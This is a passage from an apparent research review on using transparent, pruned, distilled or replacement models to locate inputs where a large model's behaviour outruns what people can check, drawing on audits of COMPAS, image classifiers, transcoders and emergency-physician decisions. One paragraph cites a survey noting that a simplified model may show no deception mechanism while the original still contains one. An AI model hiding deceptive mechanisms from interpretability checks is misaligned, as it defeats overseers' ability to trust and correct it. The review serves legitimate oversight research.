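Tan and colleagues offer several explanations and do not claim to know which is right. One is a shortage of data, since only 3 per cent of the people in the records were between 18 and 20, 0.5 per cent were over 70 and 19 per cent were women. Another is that COMPAS may be too simple. The risk for very young defendants depended strongly on combinations of age with sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. A score that cannot represent such combinations might compensate by rating the whole age group as low risk. For people over 70, the developers may have kept the score simple on purpose. The racial difference is harder to interpret because the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination, a systematic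 form of label noise.

COMPAS may also use features that are not in the ProPublica data, and there is good evidence for this. The correlation between the two models' errors was about 0.1, compared with almost zero for the other scores in the study. The mimic model also copied COMPAS badly, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally common, guessing the average every time would give an error of 2.9. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can represent interactions, did no better. Adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was not the problem. If a missing feature is related to race or sex, some of its effect will appear in the mimic model as an effect of race or sex, so those rows of the table are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

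Rudin's four-line rule list, which also comes from Broward County data, begins by predicting an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. If the outcome data are accurate for this group, the difference at ages 18 and 19 is the reverse of a gap case, because the transparent model captures a pattern that the opaque one misses. Anyone who knew the rule could object to a low score for a 19-year-old man.

Distill-and-Compare is also poorly suited to finding gap cases. Both of its models are additive, so their curves leave out anything the opaque model does that an additive model can't copy. That may include part of a large model's advantage. An auditor looking for gaps would learn more from the cases where the mimic model copies the scores badly.

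### Searching for the largest deviation

Average curves can also miss a rare but disastrous output. To find the worst one, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that people already trust. They search a set C of possible inputs for the one on which the two are furthest apart:

maximum deviation = the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) for any x in C

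D measures the distance between two predictions. Two yes-or-no answers can only match or differ, so Wei and colleagues compare the probabilities or scores behind the answers. The set C should contain every input the model could receive, even unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The search does not require recorded outcomes.

The reference model could be a score that a profession has used for decades, such as the FICO credit score or the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk. It could also be a new interpretable model that experts have examined, or an older model with a long record of safe use.

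A search like this could go on forever with an unrestricted model, because there may be infinitely many inputs to try, but the structure of interpretable models makes it finite. A decision tree, for example, divides inputs into boxes and makes the same prediction for every input in a box. If two trees have 20 and 30 boxes, at most 600 pairs of boxes can overlap, and checking each overlapping pair once gives the exact maximum.

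Additive models allow a different shortcut. Each feature contributes separately to the score, so the auditor can find the highest possible score by picking the value of each feature that contributes most. For ten features with 100 possible values each, this takes 1,000 look-ups instead of a search through 10²⁰ combinations. Another pass gives the lowest score. If the reference model is a tree, the auditor repeats this in each of its boxes. The shortcut works most simply when any value of one feature can occur with any value of another. An auditor who assumes this without checking could end up with an impossible worst case, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of work experience.

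For a model made of many trees, the method can bound the maximum but may not find it exactly. For neural networks, Wei and colleagues had only a general search that treats the model as a closed box. The guarantees are therefore weaker for the large models that most need oversight than for models that people can already read.

A large deviation is also ambiguous. Wei and colleagues point out that the new model may differ from the reference because it has captured a useful pattern, and they treat a large deviation only as a possible reason to investigate. Extreme inputs are particularly hard to judge because there may be no similar case on record.

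### Letting simple rules answer first

Hybrid models build the comparison into the system. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) describes a version that first checks each input against a short set of rules. If a rule applies, it gives the answer. Otherwise, the input goes to an opaque model. The inputs that no rule covers form an explicitly defined region.

One of their hybrids predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It has two rules, both of which predict a lower income:

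- the person has no capital gains or losses, at most 13 years of education and no bachelor's degree, and does not work in technical support;
- the person is 41 or younger, has no capital gains, works fewer than 40 hours a week and does not have a civilian spouse.

These rules covered 71.6 per cent of people. The hybrid was right 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for the opaque model alone. Anyone can tell from the rules which people are left to the opaque model. Both rules require zero capital gains, for instance, so everyone with a capital gain goes to the opaque model. In a survey about young people's exposure to violence, two rules covered 80 per cent of respondents, and the hybrid predicted delinquency slightly better than the opaque model alone (90.6 against 90.4 per cent).

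The way that researchers train these hybrids shows how close the uncovered region comes to a gap region. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

error rate + λ × (number of rules) + β × (share of inputs left to the opaque model)

The weight β effectively penalizes use of the opaque model. If β is 0.05 and we ignore the penalty for extra rules, assigning a group of inputs to a rule lowers the total as long as the rule's error rate on that group is less than five percentage points above the opaque model's. If the search has found the best rules, the uncovered inputs are therefore those where every available rule does worse than the opaque model by at least β. The rules also cover groups on which both models do equally badly.

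The search often doesn't find the best rules. The methods that Ferry and colleagues reviewed start from random choices, and the share of inputs that the rules cover can change a great deal from one run to the next. One of these methods, Companion Rule List, produces a series of hybrids whose rules cover more and more inputs. Ferry and colleagues ran it with ten random seeds on COMPAS data. In half of the runs, a user who wanted the rules to cover at least 50 per cent of cases would have had to accept about 75 per cent. On census data, a user who wanted at least 25 per cent would have had to accept 50 per cent in half of the runs. When coverage rises from 50 to 75 per cent, at least a quarter of all inputs move from the opaque model to the rules.

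Ferry and colleagues' own method lets the user set the minimum share of inputs that the rules must cover, then proves that no other rule list of the permitted kind scores better on the training data. The result no longer depends on luck in the search, but this may not settle which inputs the rules should cover. Where a rule and the opaque model give the same answers, either can handle the inputs without changing any output. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with four hybrids that behave identically but cover different regions. A supervisor who assigned reviewers to the uncovered inputs would have them check different inputs for each hybrid.

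### Repeating the split

Rules about age and education are easy to write because each is a column in a table. A photograph has no such columns, only pixels. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, deal with this by using concepts that people can recognise, such as grey legs or a solid belly pattern, which they extract from a trained image network. Their procedure, "route, interpret, repeat", has three steps:

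1. A selector sends some images to a simple model and passes on the rest.
2. The simple model classifies its images with logical formulas about the concepts.
3. A new network learns to handle the images that the selector passed on, and the procedure starts again with that network.

The procedure stops once the simple models cover at least 90 per cent of images or the accuracy of the last network falls below 70 per cent. In seven combinations of dataset and network, three to six simple models covered between 90 and 98 per cent of held-out images. In one test on bird species, the simple models were 91 per cent accurate on the 95 per cent of images they covered, while the original network was 92 per cent accurate on all images.

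The images left at the end were the hardest, and the original network did badly on them too. The network's many mistakes make this region worth reviewing, but it is not a gap region.

The formulas make the system look more transparent than it is. A person can follow the reasoning from "grey legs" to a species, but not how the network classified the legs as grey. The selector is also a neural network, so the boundary of the leftover region has no plain description like the one in the census example.

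One result suggests that people might be able to help with difficult images. Ghosh and colleagues took the images that the last two simple models handled and corrected up to 20 of the concept readings. Accuracy in the bird test rose from 91 to 96 per cent. The corrections came from the dataset, not human reviewers, but many people could judge from a clear photograph whether a bird has grey legs. The models may have difficulty with some inputs because they misread details that are plain to a person.

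The formulas can also expose a mistake that is hard to see in the network itself. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. It recognised 96 per cent of waterbirds on water but only 67 per cent of those on land. The formula for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest", which showed that the network was relying on the background. After they removed the background information from the network and extracted new simple models from it, accuracy on waterbirds was about 90 per cent on both water and land.

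### Could a better simple model close the gap?

In the Moral Machine study, improving the transparent model closed the gap to the network, and the same may often be possible elsewhere. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth and argues that many tasks have a simple model as accurate as any complex one. Often a great many different models fit the data about equally well, and so many models are likely to include a simple one. If they do, a gap may mean only that the team did not look hard enough for the simple model.

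The audits by Tan and colleagues fit this view. They report AUC, the chance that a model scores a random case where the outcome occurred higher than a random case where it did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data, a linear model and a random forest both reached 0.73. The linear model scored slightly higher on loans and on shootings in Chicago, and the random forest scored higher only on police stops in New York (0.87 against 0.84).

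Wang and Lin found larger gaps in their experiments. This table compares the most accurate of their three opaque models with their most accurate transparent model, counting only models with fewer than 30 rules and trees of similar size.

| Task | Opaque model | Short rules or tree | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | 1.8 |
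| Whether police frisk a person they stop | 70.2% | 67.9% | 2.3 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | 9.6 |

The coupon task is the clearest exception to Rudin's argument, though a better transparent model might still exist. On the delinquency task, whether a transparent model matched the opaque ones depends partly on what counts as transparent. A linear model reached 90.9 per cent, better than any of the opaque models, but it used 303 weights, and Wang and Lin consider it hardly interpretable.

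*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), a more recent comparison, found a small but consistent gap on public datasets about subjects such as tumours, spam and wine. Four kinds of opaque model had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with a flexible curve for each feature and 0.883 for a linear model. Out of 1,000 pairs of cases with different outcomes, the opaque models would therefore rank 17 more pairs correctly than the additive model.

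Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed half of the gap between the linear model and the opaque ones. That half came from choosing too simple a model, which supports Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions between features. They prove that when features are independent, the best additive summary of a model leaves out exactly the interactions. Features in real data are usually related, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. Adding a few terms for pairs of features, as Tan and colleagues did, might close some of the remaining gap. The model with curves is also less transparent than the comparison assumes, because the spam dataset has 57 features and few people could keep 57 curves in mind.

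These are averages over tables with at most a few dozen columns, and the gap can be much wider elsewhere. In one of the bird tests by Ghosh and colleagues, the best model designed from the start to base its predictions on concepts was right 77 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for the opaque network. But the simple models extracted from the network covered 90 per cent of the images and were right on 86 per cent of those, so much of the gap came from using a single simple model for every image.

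A team could respond to the objection by using two transparent models. The first would be the score or set of rules that reviewers already use, like the long-established reference models that Wei and colleagues recommend. The second would be the most accurate transparent model that a thorough search can find. Reviewers may only need to learn a new rule for cases where the second model succeeds and the first fails. If only the large model succeeds, nobody has yet found a simple rule to teach them, so there is more reason to expect that oversight will be difficult.

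### Benchmark models in banking

US bank supervisors mention comparisons between models in their current guidance, but only briefly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It lists "benchmarking to other models" as one way to assess a model's design when examining the underlying theory is less practical. The passage does not specify that the benchmark should be transparent. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it.

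The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A good transparent benchmark is easier to build for the traditional models it covers than for the language models it leaves out. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which had co-issued the guidance, published a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. According to Newsroom America, the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

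The Federal Reserve guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. A reviewer with all three could still overlook certain kinds of error. The audits above cannot show which kinds, because they compared models with each other and with recorded outcomes, and nobody in them had to decide whether to accept an output.

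An audit can provide the groups of cases for such a test. Using the census hybrid, researchers could show reviewers the opaque model's answers for people the rules cover and for people they don't, with the same proportion of wrong answers in each group. If reviewers caught the same share of wrong answers in both groups, that would count against the proposal, even if the opaque model performed much better than the rules.

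## What smaller and simplified models fail to copy

A team could also look for gap regions by making a smaller or simpler copy of the large model and noting where the two give different answers. This needs no recorded answers, because the team compares the copy only with the original. Researchers already make such copies to save computing power or to explain what a model does, and a good copy matches the original's answers on most inputs. Where it doesn't, the original might be doing something complicated, or the copying might have gone wrong for an unrelated reason.

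### Removing 90 per cent of a network

*Pruning* a neural network means setting many of its weights to zero. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and 30 with no pruning. On ImageNet photographs, networks that kept 10 per cent of their weights were right 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the full networks.

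To find out which images pruning affected, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer among the 30 full ones, and flagged an image as a "pruning identified exemplar" if the two differed. At 90 per cent pruning they flagged 5,136 test images, or 10.27 per cent. The figure was 2.16 per cent for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 16.17 per cent for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

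Voting among 30 networks reduces the effect of luck in individual training runs but doesn't remove it. Hooker and colleagues also tried storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which hardly changes a network. Accuracy only fell from 76.68 to 76.65 per cent, yet they still flagged 2,019 images. The networks were presumably almost evenly split on these images, so a few different votes changed the winner. A similar number of the 5,136 images may have been flagged for the same reason.

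The full networks also did badly on the flagged images, getting 39.81 per cent of them right, against 76.75 per cent of all test images, so most of the flagged images are probably not gap cases. This helps a supervisor, because reviewers would have mistakes to catch. By these figures, the flagged tenth contains about 27 per cent of the full networks' mistakes. Hooker and colleagues suggest using the method to select a manageable number of unusual images for people to inspect. But these results are about the networks' mistakes and don't yet support the claim about reviewers.

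### What people saw in the flagged images

The human part of the study bears more directly on that claim. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 participants to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, half of them flagged, in random order. The participants did not know which images were flagged.

| Description | Flagged images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or too little information to arrive at it | 20.05% | 8.90% |
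| Several objects, more than one reasonable label | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Fine distinction between similar categories | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| Cartoon, painting or sculpture of the object | 5.76% | 3.43% |

The fine distinctions are the best evidence here for assumption 2, that people fail where the simpler model fails. Most people can't tell a rock crab from a fiddler crab or a cuirass from a breastplate, so they would probably miss a wrong answer. Images that require such distinctions were almost five times as common in the flagged group.

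Much of the rest of the table concerns faults in the task. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, and the recorded answer is "paddle", a network that answers "canoe" is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. About a fifth of the flagged images had a wrong or inadequate label. Northcutt and colleagues found the same label noise in ImageNet by a different method. Hooker and colleagues ask whether the growth in network size is solving a problem that better data cleaning would solve with fewer resources.

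The last two rows don't support the proposal either. Blur makes a picture harder for people, but corrupted images were no more common in the flagged group. Cartoons and paintings were somewhat more common there, although people usually recognise a cartoon dog easily. Uncommon attributes were over-represented in the flagged CelebA faces, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that full networks use most of their capacity on rare cases, but a case that is rare in a dataset can still be easy for a person.

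The study has two further limits. It did not measure a catch rate, because participants described images and never had to accept or reject an answer. It also compared two opaque models. Removing 90 per cent of the weights from a network this large leaves more than two million, too many for anyone to follow by hand, so the pruned network is a poor stand-in for what a person can understand.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

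Pruned networks lose much more accuracy than full ones on some kinds of images unlike those in training. Hooker and colleagues found that 90 per cent pruned networks were about 5 per cent less accurate, in relative terms, than full networks on ordinary test images. The gap grew to 40 per cent when they added shot noise, a kind of speckle, but only to 8 per cent when they altered the brightness. A copy that seems close on familiar data can therefore be a bad guide to how the original handles unfamiliar data, and how bad depends on what has changed.

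In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in models that researchers simplify to explain them. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the right closing bracket in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To do this, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It uses attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and draws the most information from the best match.

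Friedman and colleagues simplified the models by compressing these lists. With as few as four numbers in each list, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A version with eight numbers per list did badly on brackets nested 11 and 12 deep, which was deeper than in training, while the original often succeeded. The compressed lists apparently kept a coarse distinction, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost the finer detail that the original needed in unfamiliar cases.

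One simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues made the model give all its attention to the best-matching earlier bracket instead of spreading it over several. This version was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested brackets, so someone using it to predict the original's behaviour would have overestimated the original's accuracy, whereas the compressed versions led to underestimates. The direction of the gap can therefore depend on how researchers simplify the model.

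Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in slightly larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models had trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The drop in agreement was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. The researchers counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement is a gap case.

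These gap cases would be easy to check. When a variable name has already appeared a few lines above, a programmer can compare the two spellings at a glance. The original model needs a precise mechanism to copy the name, and compression damages that mechanism, but how precise the mechanism must be has little to do with how hard the result is for a person to judge.

The experiments also suggest that a team searching for gap regions should not compare a model with its simplified version only on held-out cases of the familiar kind. The team may find almost no gap there and conclude that the simple version explains the model. The gap might appear only after the model is in use and the inputs change, when reviewers have the least experience to go on. However, these models were tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

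### Replacement models for language models

Researchers have since built much more ambitious simplified versions of language models. Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons, many of which seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a substitute for such a block, trained to reproduce its output from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as the first letter of a particular word.

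In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the neuron blocks of an 18-layer language model in this way. The largest version had 10 million features. Given the same passages, the original and the replacement predicted the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) 50 per cent of the time.

The test was harder than that figure suggests, because Ameisen and colleagues had excluded words that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement therefore failed on half of a set of moderately difficult words that the original got right, so half of the test was, in effect, gap cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, but on its own selection of prompts. The two figures are hardly comparable, and neither measures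 the share of a model's behaviour that people understand.

A replacement model is more readable than a pruned network, but it is still not transparent. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the features influence one another. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The method also leaves the original model's attention unchanged. When one of Anthropic's models answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed a feature for the correct option leading to the answer "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Anyone who knows the date can still check that answer without knowing how the model reached it.

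When the features fail to reproduce part of a block's output, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amount as an unexplained "error node". In one example, someone asked the model to write password-stealing software, with the letters of the request scrambled. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error nodes. They find this unsurprising because the text was so unlike the transcoder's training data. The model refused, and a person who could make out the word "passwords" would have had little trouble judging that the refusal was right.

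The size of these reconstruction errors may not be a good guide to where the replacement gives different answers. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons and added a small trained correction. This model reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-word probabilities were closer to the original's. Some of what the transcoders captured therefore made no difference to what the model wrote. A team that used reconstruction error to find gap regions could spend its time on details that never affect an answer.

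These results are part of a wider reassessment of whether transcoders are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons could describe its computations about as compactly as features from sparse autoencoders, a related kind of learned substitute. Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders were close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these features often made up about half of all feature activity.

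They also trained transcoders more than once to see which features came back. In a set of about 32,000 features, roughly 94 per cent of the neuron copies had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9 per cent of the other features. Many of the unstable features still respond to something a person can name. In a sample of two-word phrases, about three-quarters had a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, while almost none had such a neuron in ordinary models. But a second transcoder trained on the same model would probably fail on somewhat different inputs, and a model built from neurons would fail on others again. Before calling any of these sets of inputs a gap region, a team should check that it persists when they repeat the training.

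Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the underlying difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps, so a simplified model that matches the original's outputs may still misrepresent how it works. In their example, researchers find no mechanism for deception in the simplified model, but the original could still contain one. They suggest testing fidelity by making corresponding changes inside both models and comparing the effects. They also hope for a theory that would set an upper bound on how much two models with similar outputs can differ internally.

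The proposal compares only answers, but it still faces this problem because it implies that people have less to worry about where the transparent model and the large model agree. This inference is safe only if the large model reaches those answers in roughly the same way as the transparent model, or at least keeps agreeing with it when the inputs change. Matching answers on past cases are weak evidence for either.

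### Students that are too simple

Distillation, which Tan and colleagues used to copy secret risk scores, tests more directly whether a simpler model (the student) can do what a larger one (the teacher) does. A student may fail to copy its teacher for at least three reasons. It may be too simple to represent what the teacher does, its training data may leave out the relevant inputs, or the teacher's outputs may be poor material to learn from. Failure is a sign of complex inputs only when the student is too simple.

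Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives a mathematical account of when copying is possible. The error of a student g is the chance that it disagrees with the teacher f on a randomly drawn input x:

error = P(g(x) ≠ f(x))

There is no reason to expect that an arbitrary neural network has a close copy among, say, small decision trees. It depends on whether the network's weights contain a suitable structure. Suppose, though, that for every teacher of a certain kind some student in the simpler family can come as close as anyone likes. Then the number of example inputs needed to get the error below ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, is proportional to

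log(1/δ) / ε

For an error of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the number of examples needed is about 300 times some constant. This number doesn't grow with the size of either family of models. So in this favourable case, if a student still copies badly after thousands of examples, a shortage of examples probably isn't the reason.

The theorem guarantees that a few examples contain enough information, but it gives no quick way to find the student, so a failed attempt may only mean that the search was poor. If no student can copy the teacher perfectly, finding the best available one may take a great many examples, and in some cases no finite number is enough.

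Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, measured the effect of a student's size directly. They trained image classifiers to be *robust*, meaning that they give the right answer even after someone makes small changes to the pixels to fool them. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 models, using six methods with ten random starts each. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, all 60 models of the smallest design got the same 8,979 wrong, compared with 1,559 for the largest design.

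There are at least 7,420 images that no copy of the smallest design learned but at least one copy of the largest did. The small networks failed on these images regardless of training method or random start, which makes it much more likely that limited capacity is the cause. This comparison is probably the cleanest way to identify the kind of gap region the proposal needs.

People may still not struggle in this region. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of things like frogs, ships and trucks, and the pixel changes are usually too slight for a person to notice, so most people would presumably name most of these images correctly.

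Lee and Chung also found that these images can make the student less robust on others. Some robust teachers are confident about images that the student can't learn, while others are uncertain. In Lee and Chung's mathematical model, a confident teacher forces the student to memorise random noise to get such images right. An attacker can exploit that noise, which brings the student's accuracy under attack close to chance even on inputs that it could have learned. An uncertain teacher doesn't have this effect.

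Their experiments with real images gave the same result. Averaged over five methods of distillation, students of a confident teacher were right 40.7 per cent of the time under a standard attack, compared with 50.6 per cent for students of an uncertain one. The confident teacher's students had also fallen 7.2 percentage points below their best accuracy during training, compared with only 0.5 for the other group. The first group's mistakes would therefore include both images that were too hard for the student and images that it had nearly mastered before the noise reduced its accuracy.

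### Gaps in the training data

A student can also fail on a kind of input because the data used to build it contained no examples of that kind. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their own results. They derived their method of compressing the attention lists from 1,000 training strings, none of which contained very deep nesting. The compressed model might have been more faithful at those depths if they had included some deeper examples. The error nodes on the scrambled request for malware may have a similar cause.

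To test whether a gap comes from the student's training data or its limited capacity, the team can run the teacher on many more inputs from the suspected region, train the student on the teacher's answers and see whether the gap closes. If it does, the student had enough capacity, and the gap reflected the choice of training data. If it doesn't, a lack of capacity becomes more likely, though not certain. Friedman and colleagues point out that a simplified model may keep only the patterns that the original represents most strongly. A pattern can be important in unusual cases but represented only weakly in the original's internal numbers, so a compression method could discard it even when the data include examples of it.

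If more data closes the gap between a simple model and a large one, people might also be able to learn the pattern from examples, as reviewers do when they train on a new type of case. But that data may be hard to obtain for the inputs that worry a supervisor, because those inputs are rare or have not happened yet.

### Teachers that teach badly

The clearest evidence that failure can come from the teaching is an experiment in *Distillation Traps and Guards* by Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026). They further trained Gemma-3-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, to make one version that was easy to learn from and another that was hard. Both versions were rewarded for right answers and penalized for drifting far from the original. They differed in one additional reward term, which favored text that a much smaller model would assign a high probability in the first version and a low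 probability in the second.

Zhan and colleagues then distilled each teacher into a model with 4 billion parameters. On one set of mathematics problems, this smaller model was right 41.3 per cent of the time before distillation.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Original (best of the usual methods) | 63.9% | 49.5% |
| Trained to be easy to learn from | 65.6% | 52.3% |
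| Trained to be hard to learn from | 64.9% | 16.5% |

Each row used the same problems and the same starting student, and the three teachers were about equally accurate. Yet the student's accuracy differed by almost 36 percentage points between the last two rows. Anyone who compared only the teacher and student in the last row would find a large number of gap cases, including many problems that the student could solve before it had a teacher.

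In some failures, the student reached a correct intermediate answer, began to check it and then changed to a wrong one. When Zhan and colleagues gave the teacher the same working up to that point, it kept the correct answer in 89 to 95 per cent of cases. The student evidently had the knowledge it needed but had become unable to stop. A reviewer might find it easier to spot where such a solution went wrong than to solve the problem.

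The hard-to-learn-from teacher was artificial, built partly to show how companies could protect their models from copying, but ordinary teachers have a milder form of the same problem. Zhan and colleagues had students write several solutions to each question and compared the likelihoods the teacher assigned to them. For Gemma-3-12B, a wrong solution scored better than a right one on 23 per cent of problems in the mathematics set above. For Qwen3-32B, another language model, the figure reached 66 per cent on a test of specialist knowledge. A student that learns from such scores will sometimes move towards wrong answers.

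A team can partly rule out bad teaching by also training the student directly on recorded answers, without a teacher. If this version succeeds on inputs where the distilled version failed, the student was capable of handling them. Using several different teachers would also help. The proposal's basic procedure avoids this problem because it trains the transparent model on recorded answers, but this exposes the model to errors in the records, which a good teacher would partly smooth out.

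### Small models that fail but still track large ones

All of these comparisons score answers as right or wrong, or as the same or different. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, show how much this scoring can hide. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different collections of text and measured how well each model predicted the right answers on six tests. The largest model had 760 million parameters, while one of the small ones had 57 million and took 1/175 as much computing power to train.

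The collections of text that made the large model better generally made the small one better too, even on tests where the small model did no better than random guessing. On one of these tests, HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, the probabilities the small model gave to the right answers rose and fell with the training data in much the same way as the large model's. The small model seems to have had a weaker version of something the large model had. A count of gap cases would miss this and treat the small model as having learned nothing useful for the test, because its answers were right only by chance.

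If that is common, then in many gap cases the large model may be using a pattern that the small one also uses, only more reliably. A person who understood the small model might then have a good idea of what the large one was doing. Measuring the gap in bits would capture some of the difference in reliability.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared models across choices of training data, so they did not show that questions that are hard for a small model are also hard for a large one. On single questions, the two models' results were closely correlated for most of HellaSwag but less so for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computing power than the largest, also predicted the large model's results poorly on SQuAD and on a trivia test. Even the small models had tens of millions of parameters. A short rule list gives the same answer to every case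 that matches a rule, so it may lack the faint signal found in those models.

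## Records of decisions by doctors and chess players

Assumption 2 is that people fail where the transparent model fails. To test it, researchers need records of people's real decisions and a way to tell which were mistakes. Hospitals keep such records, but usually nobody knows what would have happened after a different decision. There are records of hundreds of millions of chess games, and for some positions a computer can look up with certainty whether a move was a mistake.

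### Whom emergency doctors test for a heart attack

Someone who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and nausea may have a newly blocked artery in the heart, or only acid reflux. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries risks such as kidney failure and stroke, so doctors first judge who is likely enough to need it. Some patients first have a cheaper "stress test", which monitors the heart during exercise.

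Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the two tests on 3 per cent of visits, and 14.6 per cent of the tested patients were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a large model on three-quarters of the patients to predict which tests would lead to treatment, and kept the rest for studying the doctors' decisions. The model combined decision trees with a linear model and used 16,405 variables, including past laboratory results and the main symptom on arrival.

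The researchers used the model to sort patients into groups, then looked at what had happened to each group. They did not assume that the model was right whenever it disagreed with the doctors.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per year of life gained | Visits on which doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of tested patients | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
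| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Doctors do respond to risk, since they tested far more often in the last row than in the first. But at a common threshold of $150,000 per year of life, 62 per cent of the tests were not worth their cost. Doctors also left most visits in the highest-risk group untested.

Those untested visits are harder to judge because no one knows what a test would have found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and confirmed heart damage over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2 per cent. Among untested patients in the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6 per cent had one.

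### What the doctors could see

A doctor sees how ill the patient looks, hears the whole story and can read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, but the model had none of this information. Taken at face value, its predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as all the actual tests in the held-out data produced. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that implausible. When they added ECG traces for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of those patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

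So part of the disagreement was the large model's mistake. A team looking for gap cases would run into the same problem wherever people's decisions determine which answers get recorded. If the team filled in the missing answers with the large model's predictions, it would count some sound human decisions as failures.

Doctors may also have recognised the danger but judged that a patient was too frail for treatment. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap procedure that doctors order on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk group of these patients, 4.3 per cent had an adverse event within 30 days, still more than twice the threshold.

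They also found a natural experiment. The nurses who assess patients on arrival can influence whether a doctor orders a test, and testing rates vary from shift to shift. Patients who happened to arrive on a high-testing shift did no better on average, but those at high predicted risk were less likely to die. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the highest-testing shifts would reduce their one-year mortality of 7.7 per cent by 2.5 percentage points. Doctors therefore seem to have missed treatable cases, although we can't tell from the data which untested patients those were.

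### The size of model that best fits the doctors

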